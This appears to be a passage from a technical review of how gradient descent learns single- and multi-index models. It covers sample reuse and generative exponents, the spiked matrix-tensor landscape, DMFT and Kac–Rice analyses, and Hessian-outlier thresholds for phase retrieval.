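The second step therefore contains powers of the label, even though the loss has not changed. At a random start, u is nearly independent of z = w\*·x, so each term's pull towards w\* is an average over u multiplied by E[yz], E[y²z] or E[y³z]. For y = He₃(z), the first two expectations are zero, but E[y³z] = 324. If ηd is of order 1 and the y³ term's average over u is not zero, the weights move along w\* as if the information exponent were 1. If the second step used a fresh sample, the projection would not depend on that sample's label in this way.

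Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, found this effect in full-batch gradient descent with n proportional to d. After one step, the weights may still have no overlap with a hidden direction, but each training input's projection onto the weights already depends on that input's label. They call this "hidden progress". They prove that, for any α > 0 and with suitable activations and step sizes, a second step weakly recovers every direction along which the input is linearly correlated with some polynomial of the label.

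In simulations with d = 5,000, n = 15,000 and He₃ as the label, a ReLU neuron reached a clear overlap with w\* in two steps, while one-pass descent learned nothing. For the even function He₄, neither method achieved weak recovery in a bounded number of steps.

These results disproved a conjecture of Abbe and colleagues that reusing samples could lower the requirement only to d^{L/2}. Two further papers then removed most of the restrictions on the target:

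- Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, take two steps on each sample before moving to the next. They prove that a two-layer network trained this way learns any single-index polynomial from order d samples, up to logarithms. Their proof uses the fact that some power of any polynomial has an information exponent of at most 2. For k\* ≥ 3, the method needs about d^{k\*−1} samples.
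- Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, prove weak recovery from order d log² d samples for polynomials of several projections. They note that some standard optimizers, such as extragradient methods and sharpness-aware minimization, already compute two gradients on the same data.

The table compares the rates for five single-index models, up to logarithms.

| Label | k | k\* | One-pass SGD | Two steps per sample | Best known efficient method |
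|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | d | d | d |
| z² | 2 | 2 | d | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d | d |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d³ | d² |

The algorithm that Lee and colleagues analyze differs somewhat from ordinary training in that it uses randomized polynomial activations, trains the layers separately, and moves only part of the way to the new weights after each pair of steps. But they also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on He₃ labels. Full-batch gradient descent reached a low test error with n roughly proportional to d, while one-pass SGD did not achieve weak recovery even with order d² samples.

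### Changing the loss or the learning rate

A different loss can transform the labels without reusing any data. The gradient of the absolute loss |y − ŷ| depends on the label through sign(ŷ − y). While the network's output is close to zero, this is −sign(y), the transformation that reduces the exponent of He₃ to 1. One-pass SGD can then achieve weak recovery with order d samples instead of d², if the activation has a non-zero average slope.

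Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show that the learning rate alone can make the same difference. They study the scheme with two steps per sample, with η as the size of the first step. In the Taylor expansion above, each further power of y has another factor of ηd. If ηd is small, the useful powers are present but too weak. Writing p_j for the information exponent of y^j, they find that the number of samples is, up to logarithms, the smallest value over j of

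(ηd)^{−2(j−1)} d^{max(p_j − 1, 1)}.

For He₃, the exponents of y, y² and y³ are 3, 2 and 1, so the three candidates are d², d/(ηd)² and d/(ηd)⁴. At the largest step size the analysis allows, η of about 1/d, the student needs order d samples. As η shrinks, the number of samples needed rises to order d² at η of about d^{−3/2} and stays there for smaller η, the same order as for one-pass SGD. Ignoring constants and logarithms, at d = 1,000 the student needs about 1,000 samples at η = 0.001, 100,000 at η = 0.0001, and 1,000,000 at any η below about 0.00003.

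Tsiolis and colleagues also propose a variant that, for each sample, updates the neuron's output weight a with learning rate η, then uses the new value to update w. It keeps the loss unchanged and updates each weight only once per sample. The new output weight contains the term η y σ(w·x), so the update of w contains y². For He₃, the number of samples needed starts to fall from d² once η exceeds about d^{−1/2} and reaches order d, up to logarithms, when η is of order 1. In their simulation at d = 50, the number of samples needed stayed constant for small η and then fell roughly as 1/η².

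Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps and reuses every sample throughout training. Tsiolis and colleagues note that the best proved bounds for full-batch gradient flow on the square loss still depend on the information exponent, but Dandi and colleagues expect it to benefit from reuse. Their view seems more plausible when n is proportional to d, because the small steps add up. After a time t, a sample's influence on its own projection is of order t/α, however small the individual steps. In the two-step scheme, the influence of a small first step cannot build up, because SGD discards the sample right afterwards. The existing bounds for gradient flow are therefore probably too pessimistic.

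### Targets that remain hard

Transforming the labels does not help with a parity such as sign(z₁z₂z₃). The label y is ±1, so any function of it has the form a + by. The generative exponent of a parity of r signs is therefore r, the same as its information exponent, so reusing data or changing the loss does not change the power of d in the number of samples needed. For r ≥ 3, gradient descent needs more than order d samples.

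Smooth functions can also be hard to learn. The label y = z² exp(−z²) is largest at z² = 1, so almost every label could come from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the probabilities of these two values are inversely proportional to their distances from 1. The average of z² − 1 is therefore zero for every label, and k\* = 4. The best known efficient method needs order d² samples, while SGD with two steps per sample needs order d³. At d = 1,000, d² is a million and d³ is a billion.

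For k\* = 4, the natural sample ratio is α₂ = n/d². Damian and colleagues show that the spectrum of the matrix in their algorithm has a BBP transition at a specific value of α₂, and their simulations at d = 4,096 agree. This value is not a sharp algorithmic threshold, because using larger tensors should lower it, though they require more computation, as in the spiked tensor model.

Small changes can make hard targets of this kind easier to learn. If we replace exp(−z²) with exp(−1.1z²), the two values of z² no longer balance and k\* falls to 2. The stability formula then gives a finite α_alg of at most about 115. Similarly, adding z₁² to the parity sign(z₁z₂z₃) lets AMP learn all three directions at a fixed α. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* describes models with k\* > 2 as mostly "fine-tuned examples".

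However, label noise does not remove this kind of hardness, because no processing of the labels, random or not, can lower the generative exponent. Damian and colleagues construct smooth link functions with every value of k\* at any noise level. A parity, though a special function, is also a natural one to want to learn.

### What the exponent leaves open

A generative exponent of 2 only means that order d samples are enough for an efficient method. The constant multiplying d can be very large, as with the label z² exp(−1.1z²) or the very noisy He₄ labels that Defilippis and colleagues studied.

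In phase retrieval, one-pass SGD needs α to grow like log d, so it has no finite α_GD. Full-batch gradient descent can reuse the same samples for all of its log d steps, so it may succeed at a fixed α, such as the value of about 6 that Montanari and Wang predict for a single neuron.

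## Why gradient descent gets trapped, and when it escapes

At a fixed α, the empirical loss of phase retrieval may have many local minima that have no overlap with w\*, and full-batch gradient descent can get trapped in them. Researchers first calculated when gradient descent avoids such minima in the spiked matrix-tensor model, where the threshold has a simple formula, and then extended the method to phase retrieval.

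### A matrix and a tensor with the same signal

In the spiked matrix-tensor model, the student sees a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor that contain the same hidden vector u. For a tensor of order 3, the entries are

Y_ij = √(λ/d) u_i u_j + Z_ij,
T_ijk = (√(2κ)/d) u_i u_j u_k + Z_ijk,

where u has length √d and λ and κ are the two signal-to-noise ratios. (The papers use the noise variances Δ₂ = 1/λ and Δ₃ = 1/κ.) With κ fixed, the tensor's signal is too weak for any known efficient method to use alone, so an efficient student has to find u through the matrix.

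Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Passed & Spurious*, study gradient flow on the negative log-likelihood of this model, with the candidate kept at length √d. Up to a constant, the loss per dimension of a candidate with overlap m is −Q(m) plus noise, where

Q(m) = λm²/2 + κm³/3.

The noise is a random function on the sphere, and its values at two candidates with cosine c between them have covariance Q(c)/d. Near m = 0 the cubic term is negligible, so the tensor hardly helps gradient flow find u, but it still makes the landscape rough everywhere.

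### Counting minima with the Kac–Rice formula

The Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of critical points of a random function. On a line, we can count the zeros of a function g by integrating δ(g(x)) |g′(x)|. For the critical points of a loss, the gradient takes the place of g and the determinant of the Hessian H takes the place of g′. The average number is then

∫ p_x(0) E[ |det H(x)| given zero gradient at x ] dx,

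where p_x(0) is the probability density of a zero gradient at x. To count only minima with a given overlap and loss, theorists restrict the integral to such points and require a positive Hessian.

The result usually has the form e^{dΣ}, where Σ is the complexity. If Σ is negative, such minima almost certainly do not exist when d is large. A positive Σ is weaker evidence that they exist, because a few unusual data sets can dominate the average.

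At a critical point with no overlap, the Hessian is

H = s (W + tI − θ v vᵀ), with s = √(λ + 2κ) and θ = λ/s,

where v is the direction of u and W is a random symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −2 and 2. The number t falls as the loss rises. At low loss t is above 2, all eigenvalues in the bulk are positive, and the critical points are minima. As the loss rises, minima become more numerous, until t reaches 2 and the bulk touches zero. Critical points with a higher loss have a number of downward directions proportional to d.

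The minima at t = 2, called the threshold states, are the most numerous and the flattest. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2019) argues that these minima therefore attract gradient flow from a random start.

By the BBP transition, H has an outlier at s(t − θ − 1/θ) once θ exceeds 1. At t = 2 this equals −s(θ − 1)²/θ, which is negative as soon as the outlier appears. Each threshold state then becomes a saddle with a single downward direction, which correlates with u. The condition θ > 1 means λ² > λ + 2κ, so gradient flow succeeds when

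λ > λ_GF = ½(1 + √(1 + 8κ)).

For a tensor of order r, 4(r − 1)κ replaces 8κ.

Deeper minima stay stable up to larger λ, because their outlier is still positive when it appears. At κ = 1, for example, λ_GF is 2. At λ = 2.3, θ + 1/θ is 2.011, so only critical points with t between 2 and 2.011 have become unstable. Exponentially many deeper minima remain until λ reaches 2.57, but a random start almost never lies in their basins of attraction.

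### Following gradient flow with DMFT

The argument so far assumes that gradient flow goes to the threshold states. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) can check this, because it describes the path itself. Physicists developed its equations for spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. As d grows, three quantities stop fluctuating from run to run and obey a closed set of equations:

- C(t, s), the cosine between the weights at times t and s (t now stands for time);
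- R(t, s), the response of the weights at time t to a small push at time s;
- m(t), the overlap with the signal.

The equation for the overlap is

dm/dt = −μ(t) m(t) + Q′(m(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t, s) Q″(C(t, s)) m(s) ds.

The μ term keeps the weights on the sphere, and Q′(m) is the pull of the signal. The integral is a memory term, which arises because the weights are exposed again to noise they have already responded to.

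The equations hold for times that stay bounded as d grows. A random start has m = 0 in this limit, and m = 0 is always a solution, so theorists start from a tiny overlap, such as 10⁻¹⁰, and ask whether it grows. While the overlap is negligible, the equations are those of a spin glass without a signal, whose long-time solution physicists have known since the 1990s. The weights move more and more slowly, μ tends to 2√Q″(1), and the integral tends to √Q″(1) m. The overlap therefore obeys

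dm/dt ≈ (Q″(0) − √Q″(1)) m.

It grows if Q″(0) > √Q″(1). Since Q″(0) = λ and Q″(1) = λ + 2κ, this is the same condition as θ > 1.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also solved the equations numerically for κ = 1. At λ = 1.5 and 1.9, the loss levelled off at the value of the threshold states. At λ = 2.3 and 2.7, it stayed near that value for a while and then dropped to the global minimum. A direct simulation with d = 65,535 agreed well with the equations.

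Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had earlier estimated the threshold without the formula, in *Passed & Spurious*. They measured how long gradient flow takes to reach half of its final overlap and extrapolated to the λ at which this time becomes infinite. They found 1.97 for κ = 1 and 1.35 for κ = 1/4, where the formula gives 2 and 1.37. They also found that gradient flow slows down considerably even where no bad minima remain, so one can infer little about its speed from counting minima.

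The formula for λ_GF is still a conjecture. *Passed & Spurious* proves the Kac–Rice count for this model, and mathematicians have proved the DMFT equations for the same model without a signal. The link between the long-time DMFT solution and recovery rests on physics arguments.

### Why AMP needs less signal

*Passed & Spurious* compares gradient flow with a version of AMP whose fixed points are stationary points of the same loss. This maximum-likelihood AMP succeeds when

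λ > ½(1 + √(1 + 4κ)),

which is always less than λ_GF. The table gives the λ that each method needs, next to the λ at which the last bad minima disappear.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| AMP with the posterior mean | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum-likelihood AMP | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Gradient flow | 2 | 1.37 |
| No bad minima left | 2.57 | 1.57 |

Gradient flow performs worst of the three methods, but it still succeeds before the landscape becomes simple. Gradient flow and maximum-likelihood AMP reach the same overlap where both succeed.

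When the overlap m is small, each step of maximum-likelihood AMP multiplies it by λ/√(λ + κ), where λ + κ is the variance of the noise in the gradient. The condition for gradient flow instead contains λ + 2κ, the variance that sets the width of the Hessian's bulk. The matrix contributes λ to both variances, but the tensor contributes κ to the gradient's and 2κ to the Hessian's. AMP avoids the extra noise because its Onsager correction cancels the feedback from earlier steps, which remains in gradient flow as the memory term.

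AMP with the posterior mean needs only λ > 1, however rough the tensor makes the landscape. When the posterior is very uncertain, its mean is close to zero, so the algorithm's estimate of u is small. The tensor enters the algorithm through products of two estimated entries, so a small estimate reduces the tensor's noise more than the matrix's. Gradient flow and maximum-likelihood AMP always keep their estimate at full length, so the tensor's noise is not reduced.

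Gradient flow therefore does worse partly because it minimizes a loss instead of averaging over the posterior. The Langevin algorithm adds noise to gradient flow so that, given enough time, it samples from the posterior. *Marvels and Pitfalls of the Langevin Algorithm in Noisy High-dimensional Inference* (2018) shows that it still does worse than AMP, because at a glass transition the posterior breaks up into many separate regions that trap the algorithm. Langevin dynamics first approaches a threshold energy, and *Thresholds of descending algorithms in inference problems* (2020) finds that the signal it needs depends on the temperature (the amount of added noise). Fitting the matrix before the tensor reduces the problem, as a later section explains.

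### The Hessian in phase retrieval

In phase retrieval, the noise comes from the finite number of samples, so the loss is no longer a Gaussian random function. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, study gradient flow on the sphere with the normalized loss

ℓ_a = (ẑ² − y)² / (a + y),

where ẑ = w·x is the student's projection and y = z² is the label. The denominator keeps rare large labels from dominating. Apart from a correction for motion on the sphere, the Hessian is a weighted sum of the matrices x xᵀ:

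H = (1/n) Σ f_i x_i x_iᵀ − μI, with f = (12ẑ² − 4y)/(a + y).

A sample has a negative weight when its label is more than three times ẑ². At a random start, ẑ is independent of y, so samples with large labels usually have negative weights. Their inputs have large projections onto w\*, so the loss curves downwards in that direction. With unlimited data and a = 1, the curvature towards w\* is about −5, but with finitely many samples the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues can hide this direction.

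The outlier condition from the spectral method applies here with −f as the preprocessing function. With h = −f/(c + f), and c again fixed by E[h²] = 1/α, a downward outlier that correlates with w\* appears if

E[h (z² − 1)] > 1/α.

The averages now run over the joint distribution of z and ẑ, which changes during training, so the Hessian can point towards the signal at one time and not at another. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, no loss can produce an outlier when α is below 1/2.

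### Three regimes

For a = 1, Bonnaire and colleagues find the following behavior as d tends to infinity.

When α is below 1.13, the Hessian at a random start has no outlier eigenvalue. Gradient flow descends to threshold states and stays there. These states have a high loss, and the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum at them touches zero.

When α is between 1.13 and 6.55, the Hessian at a random start has a downward direction that correlates with w\*, but gradient flow does not have time to follow it. The overlap with w\* starts at about 1/√d and grows exponentially, so it takes a time of order log d to reach order one. The direction's outlier eigenvalue rejoins the bulk of the spectrum after a bounded time, for example at time 3 when α = 5.05. Gradient flow then ends in threshold states again.

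When α is above 6.55, the threshold states are saddles with one downward direction, which correlates with w\*. Gradient flow first approaches them, then escapes to the signal.

The formula for f suggests why the direction disappears during training. As the student fits the data, ẑ² moves towards y, and f moves towards 8y/(a + y), which is positive and largest for large labels. As a result, the samples that initially curved the loss downward towards w\* now curve it upward. With few samples per dimension, the student can fit many labels without using w\*. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* confirms that at minima with zero overlap, the student's projections closely match the true ones up to sign.

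The 1.13 here describes the Hessian of one particular loss at a random point, and it rises to about 2.15 if a is 0.1. It is different from the α of about 1.13 at which AMP achieves perfect recovery, which does not depend on a or any other choice of loss.

To obtain 6.55, Bonnaire and colleagues needed the joint distribution of z and ẑ at the threshold states. They ran gradient descent for 60,000 steps, removing the component along w\* after each step so that the run settled at zero overlap. They then put the measured distribution into the outlier condition and extrapolated from dimensions of 512 to 2,048. When they lifted the constraint and continued from these states, gradient descent began to succeed at α of about 5.5 instead of 6.55, which they suspect is a finite-dimension effect. Ordinary runs from a random start succeed at even smaller α, because log d is not a long time at practical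 dimensions.

### Different losses, different thresholds

The first prediction for phase retrieval was much higher. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues used the loss (ẑ² − y)², without a denominator, in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020). They located the threshold states by training on randomly shuffled labels, which leave no signal to find, and recording the level at which the loss stalled. With the true labels and d = 16,384, the loss approached the same level. Runs at α = 6 stayed there, those at α = 12 had mixed outcomes, and those at α = 18 and 24 quickly found the signal. In a run at d = 2,048 and α = 10, an eigenvalue separated from the bulk just as the loss reached this level.

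They estimated the joint distribution of z and ẑ using the replica method with an approximation called one-step replica symmetry breaking, which assumes that the minima form a single level of clusters. This gave a threshold of 13.8, but most of their simulated runs already succeeded by α of about 7, and they could not explain the difference. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the early downward direction, which gradient descent can exploit at finite d. The approximation may also contribute, since for a = 1 it gives 6.9 instead of 6.55.

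*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* obtains the joint distribution from the Kac–Rice formula instead. For a = 0.01, minima with zero overlap occupy a band of loss values. Those with the highest loss become unstable towards the signal at α = 2.76, and those with the lowest loss at α = 4.39. The most numerous minima are the natural candidates for trapping gradient descent, though it is unclear which ones do. In simulations at d = 512, the loss and Hessian spectrum of trapped runs closely matched the predictions for the most numerous minima, and gradient descent began to succeed near the α at which those minima become unstable.

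The Kac–Rice count of minima stays positive until α = 7.49. At α = 6.5, the complexity is about 0.007, which corresponds to an average of roughly 10³⁰ counted minima at d = 10,000. But these points are saddles, because their Hessians have a negative outlier eigenvalue. The count still includes them because one eigenvalue out of d does not affect the bulk. Gradient descent can therefore succeed at α well below 7.49, and above α = 4.39 it does not have to avoid any true minima to do so.

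| Loss | Outlier at a random start, from α | Instability of the trapping states, from α | Source of the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ẑ² − y)² | – | 13.8 | One-step replica calculation |
| Normalized, a = 1 | 1.13 | 6.9 | One-step replica calculation |
| Normalized, a = 1 | 1.13 | 6.55 | Constrained simulations |
| Normalized, a = 1 | 1.13 | 5.94 | Kac–Rice, typical minima |
| Normalized, a = 0.1 | 2.15 | 4.65 | Constrained simulations |
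| Normalized, a = 0.01 | – | 2.76 to 4.39 | Kac–Rice, highest to lowest minima |

The three values for a = 1 estimate the same threshold by different methods, and their spread of about 1 roughly indicates the uncertainty. The choice of loss changes the threshold by more than this. As a grows, the normalized loss approaches a multiple of the loss without a denominator, so it makes sense that the thresholds rise with a towards the much larger value of 13.8. The threshold at a random start, however, falls between a = 0.1 and a = 1. A loss can therefore have a lower threshold than another at the start but a higher one at the end, and only the end matters for gradient flow from a random start as d tends to infinity.

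### The heuristic steps

The outlier condition is reliable at a random start, where w is independent of the data. Turning it into a value of α_GD for phase retrieval takes several further steps, none of which has a full proof:

- Gradient descent stalls in the threshold states, or in the most numerous minima. Simulations support this, but nobody has characterized the basins of attraction.
- The joint distribution of z and ẑ at these states is accurate enough. The replica values use an approximate structure for the minima, the constrained simulations extrapolate from finite d, and the Kac–Rice values come from an average count that unusual data sets can distort. A calculation for typical data sets would probably give a lower threshold.
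- The outlier condition still holds after training. It treats the inputs as random apart from z and ẑ, although w by then depends on all of them.
- Once a downward direction exists, gradient descent follows it to the signal and does not get stuck again on the way.

The claim that a finite α is enough has firmer support. Cai and colleagues proved in 2021 that the normalized loss has no bad minima once α exceeds some value that does not grow with d. For the loss without a denominator, the guarantees available when Sarao Mannelli and colleagues made their prediction in 2020 required α to grow like a power of log d.

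## The threshold of a two-layer network trained by gradient descent

The phase-retrieval thresholds of the previous section depend on the assumption that gradient descent stalls in the threshold states. Montanari and Wang avoid this assumption by following the weights exactly for a bounded number of steps and then computing the spectrum of the Hessian at that point. For both a single neuron and a wide two-layer network, they prove when the Hessian has an outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the hidden directions. They conjecture that this outlier determines whether training succeeds.

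### Easy and hard directions

The student network has p neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j).

Full-batch gradient descent with step size η trains the first-layer weights w_j from a random start, while the output weights a_j and the biases b_j keep their initial values. The label depends on k projections of the input. p and k stay fixed while n and d grow at a fixed ratio n/d = α.

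For a network of this kind, what matters is which hidden directions are hard. Take the label y = max(z₁, z₂), which does not change when z₁ and z₂ trade places. With z₊ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₋ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, it becomes

y = (z₊ + |z₋|)/√2.

A large label makes a large z₊ more likely, so the average of yx points along the sum of the two hidden directions, and the sum is easy. Swapping z₁ and z₂ flips the sign of z₋ but changes neither y nor z₊. The mean of z₋ is therefore zero even given both y and z₊, and the difference is hard. However, y and z₊ together determine |z₋|, so learning the difference once z₊ is known would amount to phase retrieval.

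In general, the hard subspace is the largest subspace whose projections all average to zero given the label and the projections onto the remaining directions. These remaining directions make up the easy subspace. The definition conditions on their projections because a network can use directions it has already learned to find others, as with the staircase functions of earlier sections. In phase retrieval, the only hidden direction is hard.

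### What a bounded number of steps can learn

A discrete-time version of DMFT describes the first steps of training. The loss is no longer a Gaussian random function, so the equations have to follow the whole distribution of the student's projections ẑ_t = w_t·x on the training inputs. For one neuron with a = 1 and b = 0, they are

ẑ_t = g_t − (η/α) Σ_{s<t} R(t, s) F_s,

w_{t+1} = w_t − η Σ_{s≤t} A(t, s) w_s − η A\*(t) w\* + η q_t.

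The first line describes a typical training sample, and the second describes a typical coordinate of the weights. F_s is the derivative of the sample's loss with respect to its projection at step s.

The term g_t is the Gaussian projection that a fresh sample would have. The sum after it is a memory term. Every past gradient step used this sample and so moved its projection, and R(t, s) measures how much of a change at step s remains at step t. With η = 1.5 and α = 6, one step moves a sample's projection by a quarter of F. In the second line, A(t, s) is the average response of the gradient to the student's own projections, q_t is sampling noise with variance E[F_t²]/α, and A\*(t) is the pull along w\*.

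These equations can be solved one step at a time. The quantities up to step t determine the distribution of ẑ_t, and averages over that distribution give the quantities for the next step. The amount of computation depends on t and the number of neurons but not on d.

As long as the weights have no overlap with w\*, the pull A\*(t) equals the average of F_t z. For an easy direction this average is generally non-zero, and the network learns such directions within a bounded number of steps. For phase retrieval the average is zero at every step. At the start, F₀ depends only on y and on a projection ẑ₀ that is independent of z. Given y and ẑ₀, z is +√y or −√y with equal probability, so F₀z averages to zero. The next projection ẑ₁ depends on y, ẑ₀ and fresh Gaussian noise, none of which carries information about the sign of z, so the same argument applies at each later step.

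Montanari and Wang prove in general that, after any fixed number of steps, the weights' overlap with every hard direction tends to zero as d grows, and so does that of any estimate computed from the weights visited so far. The network still changes a lot during these steps, because the memory term moves each sample's projection in the direction that reduces that sample's loss. In phase retrieval, the network therefore starts by overfitting.

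### The Hessian after t steps

At finite d, the weights keep an overlap of about 1/√d with a hard direction, which the DMFT equations ignore. Whether this small overlap grows depends on the Hessian at the current weights. For one neuron it is

H(t) = (1/n) Σ G_i x_i x_iᵀ, with G = ℓ″σ′² + ℓ′σ″,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's output. If H(t) has an eigenvalue μ < 0, each gradient step multiplies the component along its eigenvector by 1 + η|μ|. Growing from 1/√d to a constant size takes a number of steps proportional to log d.

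Textbook random matrix theory would give the spectrum if the numbers G_i were independent of the inputs apart from the label, but G_i depends on weights that gradient descent computed from the same inputs. Montanari and Wang handle this dependence by conditioning on the training run. In t steps, gradient descent uses the n × d data matrix X only by multiplying X by the successive weight vectors, and its transpose by the successive gradient vectors. Given these products, the rest of X is as random as before. The Hessian therefore equals one built from fresh inputs plus a low-rank matrix, which can move only a bounded number of eigenvalues out of the bulk.

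The bulk then follows a generalized Marchenko–Pastur law. Let s(μ) be the average of 1/(ν − μ) over all eigenvalues ν of the bulk. The law is

μ + 1/s(μ) = E[ G / (1 + G s(μ)/α) ].

If G were always 1, this would be the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law for a sample covariance matrix, with a bulk from 0.35 to 1.98 at α = 6. If enough values of G are negative, the bulk extends below zero.

### The outlier equation

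To find the outliers, Montanari and Wang reduce the d × d eigenvalue problem to the determinant of a small matrix. For one neuron, one hidden direction and 25 steps, it is 54 × 54 however large d is. Because nothing that training has computed correlates with the hard directions, these form a separate block of the small matrix. In phase retrieval the block is a single number, and the condition for an outlier at μ is

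μ = E[ G z² / (1 + G s(μ)/α) ],

where μ has to lie below both zero and the bulk.

The product Gz² is one sample's contribution to the curvature along w\*. With unlimited data, the denominator is 1 and the equation gives the average curvature in that direction. With finite data, the denominator gives less weight to samples with positive G and more to samples with negative G, because the lowest eigenvector can turn away from inputs with positive G and towards those with negative G. The function s(μ) measures how close μ is to the bulk, where this effect is strongest.

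Subtracting the bulk equation from the outlier equation gives the spectral method's condition, E[h(z² − 1)] = 1/α, with −G as the preprocessing function. The previous section applied this condition to trained weights as a heuristic. Montanari and Wang prove it for any bounded number of steps, taking the joint distribution of z and ẑ from DMFT rather than from the replica method or a count of minima.

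When the equation has a solution, the squared overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and w\* tends to

1 / ( 1 + (s′(μ)/α) E[ G² z² / (1 + G s(μ)/α)² ] ),

which is positive. When it has no solution, the overlap tends to zero for each of the lowest eigenvectors. The threshold α\*(t) is the smallest α with a solution after t steps.

An outlier alone does not show that the Hessian has an eigenvector correlated with a hard direction, because training can also create outliers whose eigenvectors have no overlap with the hard subspace. These come from the other blocks of the small matrix. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) shows a similar effect in the weights under one-pass SGD, for networks whose width is proportional to d. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the part of the weights perpendicular to the hidden direction developed an outlier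 at about 63, compared with an initial bulk edge of 4. That part contains no signal, and freezing its directions improved generalization.

For a network with many neurons, the Hessian has one d × d block for each pair of neurons. If the loss is convex, the blocks on the diagonal determine the lowest eigenvalues up to an error of order 1/p. The block of neuron j has the weights

G = ℓ′(y, f(x)) σ″(w_j·x + b_j),

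and the same outlier equation applies, with a small matrix in place of z² if there are several hard directions. Each neuron then has its own threshold, and the lowest of them is the threshold of the network.

### Why the threshold exceeds α_alg

In phase retrieval, the student's projection ẑ_t depends only on the label and on noise independent of the input. For finding w\*, the Hessian is therefore equivalent to a spectral method with a randomized preprocessing function T(y, noise). The best preprocessing function, derived in the earlier section, is T\*(y) = 1 − 1/y up to rescaling. Here the activation, the loss and the step size determine T, and none of them is designed to make T close to T\*.

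The loss can be expressed as an angle. If the bulk reaches down to zero or below, then E[h²] and E[h(z² − 1)] both equal 1/α at the threshold. Since E[(z² − 1)²] = 2, the threshold is

α\* = α_alg / cos²φ,

where φ is the angle between h and z² − 1, with the average of a product as the inner product. The optimal method has φ = 0. A threshold of 6 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.29. Part of the mismatch is the noise in T, and part is its dependence on y.

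The noise disappears if σ is quadratic near zero, with σ(0) = σ′(0) = 0, and the initial weights have length d^{−C} for a large constant C. The gradient is then negligible at first, and gradient descent is power iteration with the Hessian at w = 0. This Hessian weights each sample in proportion to ℓ′(y, 0). The initial weights must be this small to give the outlier time to dominate before they reach normal size. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* cites a related result that layer-wise gradient descent near its starting point can act like power iteration on a local Hessian and recover the hidden directions of generic multi-index models.

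Even from this start, gradient descent does not reach α_alg. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a cutoff M and linear beyond it. With M = 1 and labels y = z², it weights the samples by min(y, 1), which gives all labels above 1 the same weight and never gives small labels the opposite sign. Solving the outlier condition numerically for this function gives a threshold of about 2.1, roughly four times α_alg.

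### From the Hessian to training

The theorem on outliers applies to a fixed t as n and d tend to infinity, but gradient descent needs about log d steps to learn a hard direction. Montanari and Wang therefore take t to infinity after n and d, and define α\*(∞) as the threshold in that limit. Their result for this limit assumes that the student's projections converge as training continues. This is restrictive because in some disordered systems the state slows down without ever settling. The DMFT equations allow a numerical check.

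They then conjecture that α\*(∞) is the α_GD of the network. Above it, gradient descent would first learn the easy directions, slow down near a saddle, and leave the saddle along the negative outlier's eigenvector. Below it, no downward direction would correlate with the hard subspace by the time the overlap could have grown. Proving this would require following the weights for about log d steps, a timescale on which DMFT is no longer known to be exact, and showing that the Hessian keeps the same outlier throughout.

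*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyzes an escape of this kind in a much smaller problem. Training approaches a symmetric saddle on the bisector, then leaves it as the neurons split apart. The escape takes time of order log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest component along the saddle's downward directions during the run. From a random start in high dimension d, ε shrinks as a power of d, so the escape time is of order log d. The linear approximation predicts this time but not the full escape path, so the eigenvectors at the saddle may not be enough to describe what happens afterwards.

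The theorems also assume Gaussian inputs, an activation with bounded first and second derivatives, and nonnegative output weights. They require the loss to have bounded derivatives too, which excludes the square loss unless the labels and the activation are bounded. Without bounded derivatives, G can be arbitrarily negative and the bulk can extend to minus infinity, in which case no eigenvalue can lie below it. The case of a small, fixed number of neurons greater than one remains open, because the approximation by diagonal blocks is accurate only for large p.

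### One neuron on phase retrieval

Montanari and Wang tested the conjecture on noiseless phase retrieval with a single neuron and the Huber loss with M = 1. One activation was the GeLU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), a smooth relative of the ReLU, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The other, which they call Quad, was σ(z) = 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), which is close to z² for small z and levels off at 9.

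To compute the predictions, they solved the DMFT equations with 900,000 random samples per step for up to 25 steps, found α\*(t) by binary search, and extrapolated to infinite t with a polynomial in 1/t. For the experiments, they ran gradient descent from a random unit vector at d = 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, with 60 runs for each combination of d and α. Each run had at most 1,000 steps and counted as a success if its final overlap was at least 1/2.

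| Activation | Step size | α\*(0) | α\*(10) | α\*(∞) | Observed transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 1.5 | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 | about 6 |
| Quad | 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | about 3.6 |

At the observed transition, the success rate rose from near zero to near one, and the final overlap rose from about 0 to about 1. For d = 4,000, this transition means that the GeLU neuron needs about 24,000 samples, while AMP and the optimal spectral method need slightly more than 2,000. The gap is due to the random start, because a neuron initialized at the optimal spectral estimate would not have to find the direction through its own Hessian.

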